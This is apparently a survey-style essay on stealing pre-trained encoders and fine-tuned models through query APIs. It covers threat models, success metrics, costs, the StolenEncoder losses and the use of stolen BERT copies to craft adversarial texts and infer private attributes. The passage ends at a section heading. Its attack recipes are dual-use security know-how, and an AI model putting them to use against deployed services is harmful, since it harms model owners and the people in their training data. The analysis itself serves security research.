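# Threat models for stealing pre-trained encoders and the fine-tuned models built on them

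## Encoders, the models built on them, and the two kinds of theft

A pre-trained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers describing it. The list is useful for many tasks, including ones the encoder's makers never had in mind, so other people build services by adding a small model of their own on top. Training a good encoder is expensive. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports that training OpenAI's image encoder CLIP took 432 hours on 592 graphics processors. Building on an encoder costs far less, but it takes task data and labour that the builder may want to protect. Many owners therefore keep their models on their own servers and sell the outputs over the internet.

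The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines model extraction, or model stealing, as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. This definition covers two kinds of theft. The attacker may want a secret encoder, or may want a private model built on an encoder that anyone can download.

### From an encoder to a traffic-sign classifier

In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million weights, as the encoder f. It takes an image x of 32 by 32 pixels and returns a vector of 512 numbers, f(x), called the embedding of x. They trained the network by contrastive learning, which needs no labels. This method makes two altered versions of each image (flipped, recoloured, turned to grey) and adjusts the weights so that versions of the same image get similar vectors and versions of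 different images get dissimilar ones.

Now suppose a company wants to recognise traffic signs. It has a public dataset, GTSRB, with 39,209 training photographs and 12,630 test photographs of 43 types of sign. It passes every training photograph through f and trains a small model h, the head, to turn each embedding into a sign type. Encoder and head together form the downstream model:

g(x) = h(f(x))

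*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the training step as finding the head h that minimizes the average of ℓ(h(f(x)), y) over the labelled photographs, where y is the correct sign and ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers. This step changes only the head's parameters, so f is a frozen encoder. The simplest head is one linear layer, which computes each of the 43 scores as a weighted sum of the 512 numbers plus an offset. It has 22,059 parameters, about 0.2% as many as the encoder.

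The company can also let training change f, which is called fine-tuning. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes how this worked with BERT, a language encoder that Google had released the year before. The head starts with random weights and the encoder with the public ones, and training adjusts both together in small steps. Afterwards, the f in g(x) = h(f(x)) is a modified version of the public network. The original public network is called the base encoder. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that owners of large models more often update some layers and freeze the rest, because updating every layer takes too many resources.

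How much does an owner lose by freezing? Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, built classifiers both ways for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With a ResNet-18 the frozen version labelled 80.7% of test images correctly and the fully fine-tuned one 96.5%. With ViT-B/16, a larger network pre-trained on about 14 million images, the figures were 94.1% and 98.3%. A strong encoder makes freezing attractive, then, and freezing leaves the owner with much less to hide: if the frozen encoder is public, the head is the only secret part of the model. (Raj and Varma count training the last layer alone as a form of fine-tuning, under the name "linear probing". Usage varies, and a paper that speaks of a fine-tuned victim may mean one whose encoder never changed.)

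### What the customer buys

An embedding service, which Liu and colleagues call "encoder as a service", sells f(x). A prediction service, which they call by its older name, "machine learning as a service", sells g(x). Given the same photograph, the embedding service returns 512 numbers, which the customer can't interpret until he has trained a head on them. The prediction service returns a prediction, either as a hard label ("stop sign") or as a soft label, which gives a probability for each of the 43 sign types.

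Both kinds of service commonly charge by the query, but customers of an embedding service also pay for queries to train and test their own heads. A head works only with embeddings from the encoder it was trained on, so the customer has to buy an embedding for every training image, every test image and every image the running product receives. In 2022 the company Clarifai charged $3.20 per thousand embeddings. At that price, embeddings for the traffic-sign dataset alone cost about $166, and Liu and colleagues paid $931.60 for that dataset and three others. A customer of a prediction service has no head to train and pays only for predictions, but copying the model can still save money. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that a provider may train models cheaply and recover the expense from later queries, which fails if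 a user can extract the model for less than those queries would have cost.

The answers also differ in how much information they carry. A hard label with 43 possible values carries at most log₂ 43 bits, or about 5.4. Soft labels carry more, and an embedding is a vector of 512 real numbers. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states as a general rule that richer outputs make extraction easier, though an attacker with enough queries can often succeed with labels alone. *Can't Steal?* (2022) concludes from the richness of embeddings that encoders are more vulnerable to stealing than classifiers. This is convincing as a claim about what one query yields, but it leaves out that the encoder thief has more to reproduce, because the copy has to work for tasks that nobody has chosen yet, while a copied traffic-sign classifier only has to classify signs.

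### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and what they have to work with. Liu and colleagues divide it into goals, background knowledge and capabilities, as do Zhao, Li and colleagues in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025). *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) uses knowledge, incentives, actions and resources. None of these categories specifies which part of the victim (the model under attack) is secret. This doesn't matter when the owner hides the whole model, but it is the first thing to settle when the model is h(f(x)) and f may be in a public repository. The threat models here therefore have five parts: the secret, the goal, prior knowledge, access and budget.

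The secret may be the encoder's weights, the head, the changes made by fine-tuning, or some combination of these. The attacker usually wants to train or compute a working substitute, called the copy. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants the copy as a practice target for further attacks, so the copy has to reproduce the victim model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

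Prior knowledge covers the victim's architecture, its base encoder if it has one, and its training data. Knowledge of the training data matters because the attacker needs a set of inputs to send, called the query set or, in many papers, the surrogate or proxy dataset. Liu and colleagues consider three kinds of query set: images from the encoder's own pre-training data, new images of the same kind, and images from an unrelated source. They treat knowledge of the architecture separately, since an attacker without it can pick a powerful network and hope that it suffices. Raj and Varma remark that a real attacker typically does not know the architecture, but several studies give the attacker the victim's own architecture, partly for convenience.

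Access normally means sending inputs and reading answers, with no view of the inside. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* separates this from stealing the model file itself, which requires a break-in of some kind. Zhao and colleagues also list side channels that certain attackers can observe, such as the time or electrical power a computation takes. Tramèr and colleagues drew a distinction in 2016 that is useful for encoders. An attacker has direct access if he can give the model the feature vector on which it operates, and indirect access if he can only submit the raw input, from which the service computes the features by a step he may not know. An attacker has only indirect access to the head of a traffic-sign classifier, because the encoder computes its features. If the encoder is public and frozen, and the attacker knows which one it is, he can run it himself to compute the exact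 vector that reached the head, though he still cannot choose that vector freely.

The attacker's budget is mostly a number of queries, because queries cost money and sending many of them attracts attention. It also includes computing power and data. A success rate means little without the budget used to achieve it. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, for example, allows 500 queries in its extraction experiments and treats the resulting score as inseparable from that number.

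Changing these parts one at a time can produce several different attackers against the same victim. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) does this for encoders of graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as citations between papers). It describes six attacks that differ in the goal, the capacity of the copy or knowledge of the architecture, the query budget and the available data. One attacker has unlimited queries and wants the full model. Another has a fixed query budget, and a third has none of the training data and queries with other public graphs. A claim that graph encoders are easy or hard to steal therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker.

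### The two threat models

In their discussion of related work, Liu and colleagues draw the line that separates their attack from earlier attacks on language models. Their own target is a confidential encoder. In the earlier attacks, the victim and the copy both come from fine-tuning the same public encoder, and the target is the fine-tuned model. Part by part, the difference looks like this:

| | Stealing a secret encoder | Stealing a downstream model with a public base encoder |
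| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret | The encoder's weights, often also its architecture and pre-training data | The head, the task data, and any changes that fine-tuning made to the encoder |
| Goal | An encoder on which new heads work about as well as on the original, for many tasks | A model that matches the victim on one task |
| Prior knowledge | Some unlabelled inputs, perhaps the architecture | The weights of the base encoder or of a comparable public one |
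| Access | Embeddings | Hard or soft labels |
| Budget | Queries to an embedding service, and the computing power to train an encoder | Queries to a prediction service, and the computing power to train a head or fine-tune |

The two threat models differ most in the row on prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues start their copy from random weights, so it must learn everything from the query images and the embeddings. The attacker in Krishna and colleagues' paper starts from the public release of BERT. He therefore has most of the victim model before his first query and only needs the answers to learn what the owner added.

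However, this attack does not require the attacker to have the same public encoder as the victim. Raj and Varma assume that the attacker can get every public encoder the victim's owner could get, but they let him use a different one from the victim's. The defining feature of the second threat model is that both sides can get good public encoders. Whether the attacker has the victim's encoder depends on his prior knowledge, which can vary from case to case.

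### Four combinations

The possible cases differ in whether the encoder is secret or public and whether the service returns embeddings or predictions. The first main threat model has a secret encoder behind an embedding service, and the second has a public encoder behind a prediction service. Most experiments on stealing encoders and the models built on them use one of these two.

If a service returns embeddings from a public encoder, an attacker can download the weights instead of stealing them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of two of their targets, CLIP and an encoder that Google had trained on the ImageNet photographs. They attacked both as stand-ins for the private encoders they expected companies to build later. If a provider fine-tunes a public encoder and sells embeddings from the result, the new weights are secret. Copying that encoder is still encoder theft, but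 the attacker can start from the public weights.

In the remaining case, the encoder is secret and customers receive only predictions. Our traffic-sign company might have trained its own encoder and might return only sign types. An attacker can still copy how the model classifies signs, but answers about road signs presumably reveal little about how the encoder would handle photographs of food. Older work on stealing classifiers mostly assumes something like this, treating the whole victim model as a black box. Fu and colleagues also allow for a mixed case, in which the hidden encoder belongs to a third company that sells embeddings to anyone. Its weights are secret, but an attacker who finds out which supplier the victim's owner used can buy the same embeddings and train a head on them. Fu and colleagues devised an attack to identify the supplier.

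Researchers introduced the combinations one by one. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied small classifiers, such as logistic regressions and decision trees, through the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. For logistic regressions, they used the returned confidence scores to set up equations and solve for the model's weights. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries. In 2019 Krishna and colleagues attacked services built on BERT, where attacker and victim share a public encoder. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) kept that assumption and added a second stage, in which the attacker uses the copy to craft inputs that fool the original. Attacks on secret image encoders followed in 2022 with *StolenEncoder* and *Can't Steal?*, each presented as a first. More recent work targets harder or less familiar victims, including graph encoders in late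 2025 and, in *BESA* (2025), encoders whose owners deliberately distort the embeddings they return. According to *BESA*, most research on model stealing still concerns classifiers.

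## What the attacker wants and how success is measured

Most of the research concerns classifiers, so the standard definitions of success do too. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes four goals, which differ in how much of the victim the copy has to reproduce. Here, g is the victim classifier and ĝ is the copy, also a classifier.

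For task accuracy, the attacker wants the copy's answer ĝ(x) to equal the true label y as often as possible on ordinary test inputs x. This measure ignores the victim's answers, so a copy that corrects the victim's mistakes scores higher than one that repeats them. For agreement, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, the attacker wants ĝ(x) to equal the victim's answer g(x) as often as possible over some stated kind of input, even when the victim is wrong. Functional equivalence requires ĝ(x) = g(x) for every possible input, including random noise that no customer would send. Exact extraction requires the same architecture and the same weights.

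An attacker cannot be sure of recovering a network's exact weights through queries alone. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If you double the offset and every weight going into such a unit and halve every weight coming out of it, the network gives the same answers as before, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

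Functional equivalence is possible in principle but can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some two-layer networks of width 3k take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network only 30 units wide (k = 10) needs around 10²⁴ queries. These networks are contrived to return zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. For ordinary two-layer networks, Jagielski and colleagues give a working attack. It searches along a straight line through the input space for points where a single unit switches on or off, then calculates that unit's incoming weights from the change in slope. The attack needs the victim's raw scores at 64-bit precision, which give much more information than a label.

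### Accuracy and agreement can come apart

If the victim labels a fraction a of the test inputs correctly and the copy labels a fraction b correctly, the two models agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. If both are 90% accurate, agreement can range from 80%, when they never make a mistake on the same input, to 100%, when they make identical mistakes.

Training a copy on the victim's answers rarely achieves the highest levels of agreement with the victim, partly because training is random. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes on which their models were about 90% accurate. They gave the attacker the victim's exact training set. When the copy used different random starting weights and a different order of training examples, it agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test pictures. Matching both to the victim's raised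 agreement only to 93.7%. Without this matching, agreement on pictures made of random pixels was only 60.2%, so an agreement score means little without the kind of input used to measure it.

Agreement can exceed 93%. In the same paper, a copy of a house-number classifier reached 97.6% agreement with its victim after 4,000 queries, but that victim was 97.4% accurate. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) explains that copies reproduce a victim's correct labels much better than its wrong ones, so the victim's accuracy limits how far a copy can agree with it.

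In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure that all of them reported. Task accuracy was the most common. They point out that it is informative only when compared with the victim's accuracy, and they recommend reporting agreement as well.

### What an encoder thief has to preserve

An encoder returns no labels, so neither measure applies until someone adds a head. One alternative is transfer accuracy, the accuracy of new heads trained on the copy's embeddings. It is averaged over several tasks or listed for each, and compared with the accuracy of heads trained on the victim's embeddings. The other alternative, matching embeddings, is the average distance between f(x) and f̂(x), the vectors that the victim and the copy return for the same input x.

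A downstream thief can ignore most of what the encoder computes. The linear traffic-sign head turns 512 numbers into 43 scores, so an embedding can move in at least 512 − 43 = 469 independent directions without changing any score. A copy of the classifier can get all of those directions wrong and still agree with the victim on every photograph. An encoder thief has to match these directions too, because one of them may encode the weather or the colour of the background, and a later customer may want a head that predicts it. Since the attacker can't train for tasks that nobody has chosen, Liu and colleagues train the copy to match embeddings and use transfer accuracy afterwards as a test.

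Transfer accuracy still depends on the tasks in the test. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial text encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. People use such encoders for search by embedding a question and a collection of passages, then returning the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. This requires no head, and the usual score, nDCG@10, rates from 0 to 100 how well the first ten results are ranked. The copies started from BERT and learned from web-search questions and passages. On tests from the same source, the smaller copy of OpenAI's encoder scored 68.6 against the original's 71.7, or 96% of the original's score. On 17 other search tasks, in areas including medicine, finance and fact-checking, it averaged 43.5 against 52.5, or 83%.

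Measuring success by how closely embeddings match requires choosing how to compare them, but not choosing a set of tasks. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point in the same direction, but the straight-line distance between them is 5. The two measures are equivalent for the services that Tamber and colleagues attacked, because both services return vectors of length 1, for which the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

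### A copy turned by 90 degrees

A copied encoder can succeed when measured by transfer accuracy and fail when measured by how closely its embeddings match the original's. Suppose an encoder returns two numbers per image, (3, 1) for a photograph of a stop sign and (1, 3) for a yield sign. A thief's copy returns the same vectors rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, which puts the stop sign at (−1, 3) and the yield sign at (−3, 1).

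A new linear head on the copy can give the same scores as any linear head on the original encoder, in any number of dimensions. On the original, a customer's head could subtract the second number from the first and answer "stop" when the result is positive. This gives 2 for the stop sign and −2 for the yield sign. On the copy, a head that adds the two numbers gives the same scores, −1 + 3 = 2 and −3 + 1 = −2. If R is the rotation, w the original head's weights and z an embedding from the original, then (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z. So whatever task a customer picks later, the copy's transfer accuracy with the best linear head equals the original's.

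When the old head, which subtracts, is attached to the copy, it computes −1 − 3 = −4 for the stop sign and −3 − 1 = −4 for the yield sign, so it classifies both as yield signs.

Search fails too. Suppose a company has stored the original encoder's vectors for its photo archive and ranks archive photos by their dot product with a new photo's vector. The copy embeds the stop sign as (−1, 3). Its dot product with the stored stop sign (3, 1) is 0, and with the stored yield sign (1, 3) it is 8, so the search returns the yield sign. The search can't match any photo to its own stored vector, because the copy turns every vector by 90 degrees, which makes that dot product 0. If the company embeds the whole archive again with the copy, the search works as it did before.

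By the other measure, this copy looks like a complete failure. Its vectors lie about 4.5 away from the victim's, which is more than the vectors' own length of 3.2, and the cosine similarity is 0. That shouldn't matter to an attacker who plans to train new heads, but the copy can't yet be used to search an existing archive, or in a running product without retraining anything.

But an attacker can easily undo a rotation. In two dimensions, one embedding from the victim is enough to find the angle. For 512-dimensional embeddings, 512 linearly independent pairs of embeddings are enough to solve for the rotation. A large distance between embeddings can therefore come from a copy that would match the victim exactly once the rotation is undone, or from a copy that has learned nothing. Fitting the best linear map between the two sets of embeddings before measuring the distance would distinguish the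 two cases.

Tamber and colleagues tested the archive case on real services. They kept the victim's embeddings of the passages and used the copy to embed only the questions. With the larger copy of Cohere's encoder, the average score over the 17 tasks was 51.9, compared with 52.8 when Cohere's encoder embedded both and 47.1 when the copy embedded both. The copy's vectors were therefore aligned with the victim's well enough to search them directly. However, the 51.9 overstates the copy's quality, because the victim had embedded every passage and the copy could make errors only on the questions.

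### What the attacker could have built anyway

The attacker's gain from the theft is the difference in accuracy between the copy and a no-query baseline, which is the best model the attacker could have built from the same data, computing power and public models without querying the victim. The copy's accuracy alone doesn't show how much of it came from the victim.

Jagielski and colleagues define a successful attack partly by comparing the copy with a model the attacker could train without the victim. Their victim was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, which correctly labelled 84.2% of test images from ImageNet's thousand categories. The attacker queried the victim for labels on a tenth of ImageNet's training images and used the rest without labels. The best copy scored 64.5%. The same training with ImageNet's own labels in place of the victim's gave 62.5%, which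 fell to 61.2% without the unlabelled images. The victim's labels therefore account for 2.0 points of the copy's 3.3-point gain over plain training, and training on unlabelled images, which anyone can do, accounts for the other 1.3.

Liu and colleagues included a no-query baseline for encoders. In one comparison, traffic-sign heads reached 80.67% on the victim, 79.17% on a copy made with 2,500 queries, and 71.40% on an encoder that the attacker had pre-trained on the same 2,500 images without querying anyone. The copy closes 84% of the gap between the baseline and the victim. By the same measure, the ImageNet copy closes about 9%. A simpler version of the attack, which trains only on the original images, without altered versions, also used the 2,500 queries but reached only 51.50%, well below the no-query baseline.

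Agreement also needs a baseline. Two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if they were trained independently on different data, so a high agreement score is weak evidence of theft when the victim model is accurate.

Papers often leave out the baseline, which is how well the attacker could do without querying the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing a new attack with earlier ones that assume the same knowledge, but this doesn't show whether any of them beats that baseline. They also found that 29 of the 47 papers they examined don't mention which weights the copy starts from. If it started from a public encoder, it had some of its accuracy before the first query. This matters most when the victim is a fine-tuned public encoder, since the attacker can download the same base and train it on whatever labelled data he can find.

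### Saving fees and selling copies

An attacker may copy a service to stop paying for it, or to sell the copy's answers for less than the owner charges. Tamber and colleagues add that a local copy keeps questions private, can respond faster, and can be fine-tuned, which an honest customer might also want.

Stealing an encoder can save the attacker money on fees, but how much depends on the price of embeddings and how many the attacker would otherwise buy. In 2024, OpenAI charged $0.13 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and Cohere charged $0.10. The larger copy of OpenAI's encoder cost about $286 to make, with $88 spent on embeddings and $198 on rented computing power. The same $286 would have bought embeddings for 2.2 billion tokens, roughly three times the amount of text used in the theft. An attacker who needs fewer than that loses money by copying the encoder, even before paying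 to run the copy. Image embeddings were more expensive relative to the cost of copying. Liu and colleagues spent $16 on queries to copy the Clarifai encoder, less than 2% of their bill for embedding four datasets with it.

The value of a stolen encoder also depends on whether a free one is as good. Tamber and colleagues mention Arctic-Embed, whose free BERT-base version scored 55.1 on a standard set of search tasks, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's encoder and 55.0 for Cohere's. Their own copies, when used to encode both queries and documents, scored 6 to 9 points below the originals on the 17 tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't identical, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the free model roughly matched the originals on one set while the copies clearly trailed them on the other.

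An attacker who stole Clarifai's encoder could have had a better one for free. Liu and colleagues built the same heads on Clarifai's encoder and on their two other real-world targets, CLIP and Google's ImageNet encoder, which were both free. Both free encoders beat Clarifai's on all four tasks. On traffic signs, CLIP reached 80.5%, Clarifai's encoder 61.0% and the stolen copy 58.2%. For an attacker who only wants a general-purpose encoder, these results suggest that stealing a private encoder is as pointless as stealing a public one unless the private one is better.

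This objection doesn't always hold. A secret encoder may be better than anything public, or trained on material that nobody outside the company has, such as medical scans. The attacker may also need one particular encoder. As the rotation example shows, even a good free encoder arranges its vectors in its own way, so it can't search an archive that another encoder has embedded. Tamber and colleagues describe a related case, in which an attacker wants to push web pages up a search engine's rankings. He can use a copy of the engine's encoder to write passages that score highly on the copy, and can expect many of them to score highly on the original. A better encoder that scored passages differently would be less useful to him.

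For a downstream model, by contrast, the base encoder is free and the expensive part is the owner's labelled data. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* estimated the price of copying four text classifiers. At Google's rates, the estimates ranged from $7.10 for a classifier that sorts blog posts by topic to $520 for one that rates Yelp reviews. At IBM's rates, they were three times as high. When the attacker used product reviews as queries, the $7.10 attack produced a blog classifier with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the victim. Using five times as many queries raised the copy's accuracy to 92.8%.

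How much the attacker gains from querying the victim depends on what labels are available elsewhere. Labels for judging reviews are plentiful. The queries in that experiment were Amazon reviews, which come with star ratings, so the attacker could have trained on those ratings without querying the victim. If an insurer sorts claims into its own categories, there may be no public labels, and the victim's answers are then much more useful to the attacker.

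The evidence that companies steal models is harder to judge than the evidence that such theft is possible. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) says that competitors in the language-technology business have been caught stealing models, but its source is a 2011 Google blog post accusing Microsoft's Bing of using Google's search results. Copying results is related to model extraction, but nobody in that dispute had trained an encoder on another company's embeddings.

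### Copies as practice targets

The remaining motive is to prepare a further attack. Suppose someone wants adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make the victim give a wrong answer. The most efficient methods use the model's gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the error. A prediction service doesn't reveal gradients, but anyone who owns a copy can compute the copy's. If examples that fool the copy also fool the victim, they transfer. (This kind of transfer has nothing to do with transfer accuracy.)

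*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* tested this in 2021. The victims were BERT models fine-tuned to judge reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp and to identify the topic of news stories (the AG news dataset) and blog posts. The attacker started from public BERT and trained it on the victim's answers to other people's reviews or news articles. He then used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words in a text, put typing errors into them, such as a swapped letter or "0h" for "oh", and sent the altered texts to the victim. The paper compared this attack with three existing methods that work without gradients. The table gives the percentage of altered texts that the victim got wrong.

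| Method, and number of queries used for the copy | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG news | Blogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy's gradients, as many queries as the victim had training texts | 48.6 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 64.9 |
| Copy's gradients, five times as many queries | 47.3 | 43.3 | 53.6 | 76.5 |
| Best of the three other methods, as many queries as training texts | 27.5 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 52.9 |

Gradients clearly helped, but it is less clear how much the theft did. The other methods' scores also change with the number of queries, which suggests that the researchers ran those methods on the copy too. If so, the experiments compare ways of using a copy and don't show how much having one helps. The main experiments also leave out the obvious baseline, a BERT that the attacker has fine-tuned on public reviews and their star ratings. More queries raised the success rate on three of the four tasks,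 which is some indirect evidence that the victim's answers matter.

The same experiments show why an attacker of this kind shouldn't rely on task accuracy. On AG news, the researchers paired victims and copies of two sizes, BERT-base and BERT-large. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 89.9% to 91.0%, but the share of adversarial examples that transferred ranged from 37.2%, for a BERT-large copy of a BERT-base victim, to 59.3%, when both were BERT-large.

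Transfer rates are hard to compare across papers, because larger changes to an input fool more models. Oliynyk and colleagues collected twelve papers on image classifiers that reported these rates, and found maximum changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. A high rate may therefore be due more to large changes than to a good copy.

Chen and colleagues used copies of BERT classifiers to learn private facts about the people in the victim's training data. They set aside a tenth of each dataset as texts whose private attributes the attacker knows. The attacker runs these texts through the copy, collects its internal embeddings, and trains a small model to predict the attributes from them. He then applies that model to texts from the victim's training set. For Trustpilot reviews and blog posts, the attributes were the writer's gender and age group. For news stories, they were whether each of five frequently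 mentioned people appeared in the text.

The attack worked well on news stories, where the best copy gave it an F1 score of 84.2 (a 0-to-100 measure that counts both missed names and false alarms). Always guessing the most common answer scored 50.1, and using embeddings from public BERT without fine-tuning scored 30.6. On blog posts, the attack's average accuracy for gender and age was 66.1%, compared with 50.4% for guessing and 56.0% for public BERT. On Trustpilot reviews, it was 64.0%, compared with 61.9% for guessing. When the Trustpilot victim was XLNet-base, another public language model, and the copy was still BERT, the attack beat guessing by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

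Public BERT is a no-query baseline, which the adversarial study lacked, but it is weak and did worse than guessing on two of the three datasets. A fairer baseline would be BERT fine-tuned on public news stories with public topic labels, since any training on news might make it easier to identify names from the embeddings. Consistent with this, copies trained on the victim's outputs for outside news articles leaked more information than a copy trained on its outputs for its own training texts, which reached only 77.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that the victim's less confident outputs on unfamiliar texts reveal more, but the result would also fit if much of the information came from the articles rather than the victim.

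The attacker in this experiment also already has the text. The copied model helps him guess something about the text's author or the people in it. The guess exposes the victim's training data only if he knows from another source that the text was part of that data.

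## Copying a secret encoder from its embeddings

To copy a secret encoder, an attacker can send images to the embedding service, save the vectors it returns, and train his own network to reproduce them. This is supervised learning with embeddings in place of labels. The difficulty is that the attacker pays for every query, so he has to learn a general-purpose encoder from comparatively few images, while owners pre-train theirs on anywhere from fifty thousand to hundreds of millions.

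Liu and colleagues designed StolenEncoder for an attacker in this position. He has a small set of unlabelled images and can buy an embedding for each. By default, he doesn't know the victim encoder's architecture or the kind of images it was trained on. He also doesn't need to know which contrastive method the owner used, because his own training isn't contrastive.

Liu and colleagues pre-trained the three main victims, all ResNet-18 networks, one each on CIFAR-10, STL10 (105,000 small photographs) and Food101 (90,900 photographs of dishes). The attacker used images from ImageNet, 5% as many as in the victim's pre-training set, or 2,500 for the CIFAR-10 victim. The attacker's copy was a ResNet-34, a deeper network with about 21 million weights.

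### Three versions of the loss

Let f be the victim, f̂ the copy, and D the query set, with |D| images. The obvious thing to minimize is the average distance between the two embeddings of each query image:

L₁ = average over x in D of d(f(x), f̂(x))

Here d is straight-line distance. The attacker queries each image once and reuses the saved answer throughout training, so L₁ requires |D| queries. Training on L₁ alone is the simpler attack that fell well short of the no-query baseline. A large network can learn to match 2,500 vectors without learning much about other images.

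The usual remedy for too few images is to make altered versions of them. Let A(x) be a randomly flipped, recoloured or greyed version of x. The second version of the loss adds a term for these images:

L₂′ = average over x in D of d(f(A(x)), f̂(A(x)))

The attacker then minimizes L₁ + λL₂′, where λ sets the weight of the new term. This term helps a great deal, but the attacker makes a new alteration of every image in every epoch (one pass through the query set), and each one needs its own query. Training for e epochs therefore takes (e + 1)|D| queries. With 2,500 images and 100 epochs, that is 252,500 queries, which cost $808 at Clarifai's price.

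The third version avoids the extra queries. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to return similar vectors for an image and its altered versions, so f(A(x)) should be close to f(x), which the attacker already has. Liu and colleagues substitute one for the other:

L₂ = average over x in D of d(f(x), f̂(A(x)))

The full attack minimizes L₁ + λL₂, with λ = 20, and requires |D| queries. The table gives the accuracy of traffic-sign heads on copies of the CIFAR-10 victim, which itself scored 80.67%.

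| Loss | Queries, 1,500 images | Accuracy (%) | Queries, 2,500 images | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L₁ | 1,500 | 44.47 | 2,500 | 51.50 |
| L₁ + λL₂′ | 151,500 | 76.71 | 252,500 | 79.11 |
| L₁ + λL₂ | 1,500 | 77.73 | 2,500 | 79.17 |

So the substitution saves 99% of the queries at no visible cost in accuracy. (I wouldn't be right to call it an improvement: the same configuration scores 79.43% elsewhere in the paper, so a difference of 0.06 points means nothing.)

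By the triangle inequality, the distances in L₂ and L₂′ for any one image differ by at most d(f(x), f(A(x))), which is how far the alteration moves the victim's embedding. The substitution is therefore harmless if recolouring an image leaves its embedding unchanged, but if the victim's embeddings encode colour, L₂ trains the copy to discard that information. All the victims in the paper whose training method is public were trained contrastively, so the experiments don't cover an encoder whose embeddings change a lot under such alterations.

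The exact choice of alterations mattered little. Liu and colleagues tried every combination of cropping, flipping, recolouring and greying, and the fifteen combinations with at least one operation gave between 71.5% and 79.9%.

### What the attacker can do without

Liu and colleagues tested all three kinds of query set, with ImageNet as the unrelated source, and found that knowing the pre-training data gave the attacker no real advantage. For the CIFAR-10 victim, the copies reached 78.81% on traffic signs with the victim's own images, 78.84% with new images of the same kind and 79.43% with ImageNet. For the Food101 victim, they reached 78.20%, 77.95% and 78.12%, respectively.

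But the sources were fairly similar. All of them consist of colour photographs of everyday things, and the makers of STL10 took its pictures from ImageNet. The result supports the claim that an attacker can use one collection of ordinary photographs in place of another, but it provides little evidence about attacks on an encoder trained on X-rays.

In the second comparison, Liu and colleagues kept ResNet-34 for the copy and varied the victim's architecture. These are the traffic-sign results for victims pre-trained on CIFAR-10, with the ratio of the copy's accuracy to the victim's, their main measure of success.

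| Victim's architecture | Victim (%) | Copy (%) | Ratio (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.67 | 79.43 | 98 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.58 | 76.76 | 100 |
| DenseNet121 | 59.78 | 61.69 | 103 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 45.60 | 49.79 | 109 |
| VGG19 with batch normalization | 42.68 | 48.52 | 114 |
| MobileNetV2 | 38.75 | 47.26 | 122 |
| VGG19 | 26.88 | 41.69 | 155 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack works whatever the victim's architecture, since the copy always comes close to the victim or beats it. I.e., the attacker doesn't need to guess the architecture, provided he picks a strong one himself. (With a weaker network, such as MobileNetV2, the copy fell short of the victim.)

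But the ratios are misleading. The no-query baseline for the same 2,500 images scores 71.40%, higher than five of the seven copies. The worst copy, from the VGG19 theft, has the best ratio in the table. In those five cases the attacker would have done better without querying the victim, because imitating a poor encoder also meant learning its weaknesses.

The third comparison was between choices of the distance d. Copies made with straight-line distance reached 74.6% to 79.4% accuracy on traffic signs, depending on the victim. Adding up the absolute differences between coordinates gave 72.8% to 76.6%, and cosine distance gave only 59.1% to 61.3%. Liu and colleagues explain the last result by noting that cosine distance ignores vector length, so two embeddings can point the same way and still be far apart. Later experiments contradict this ranking of the distances.

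### Google's, OpenAI's and Clarifai's encoders

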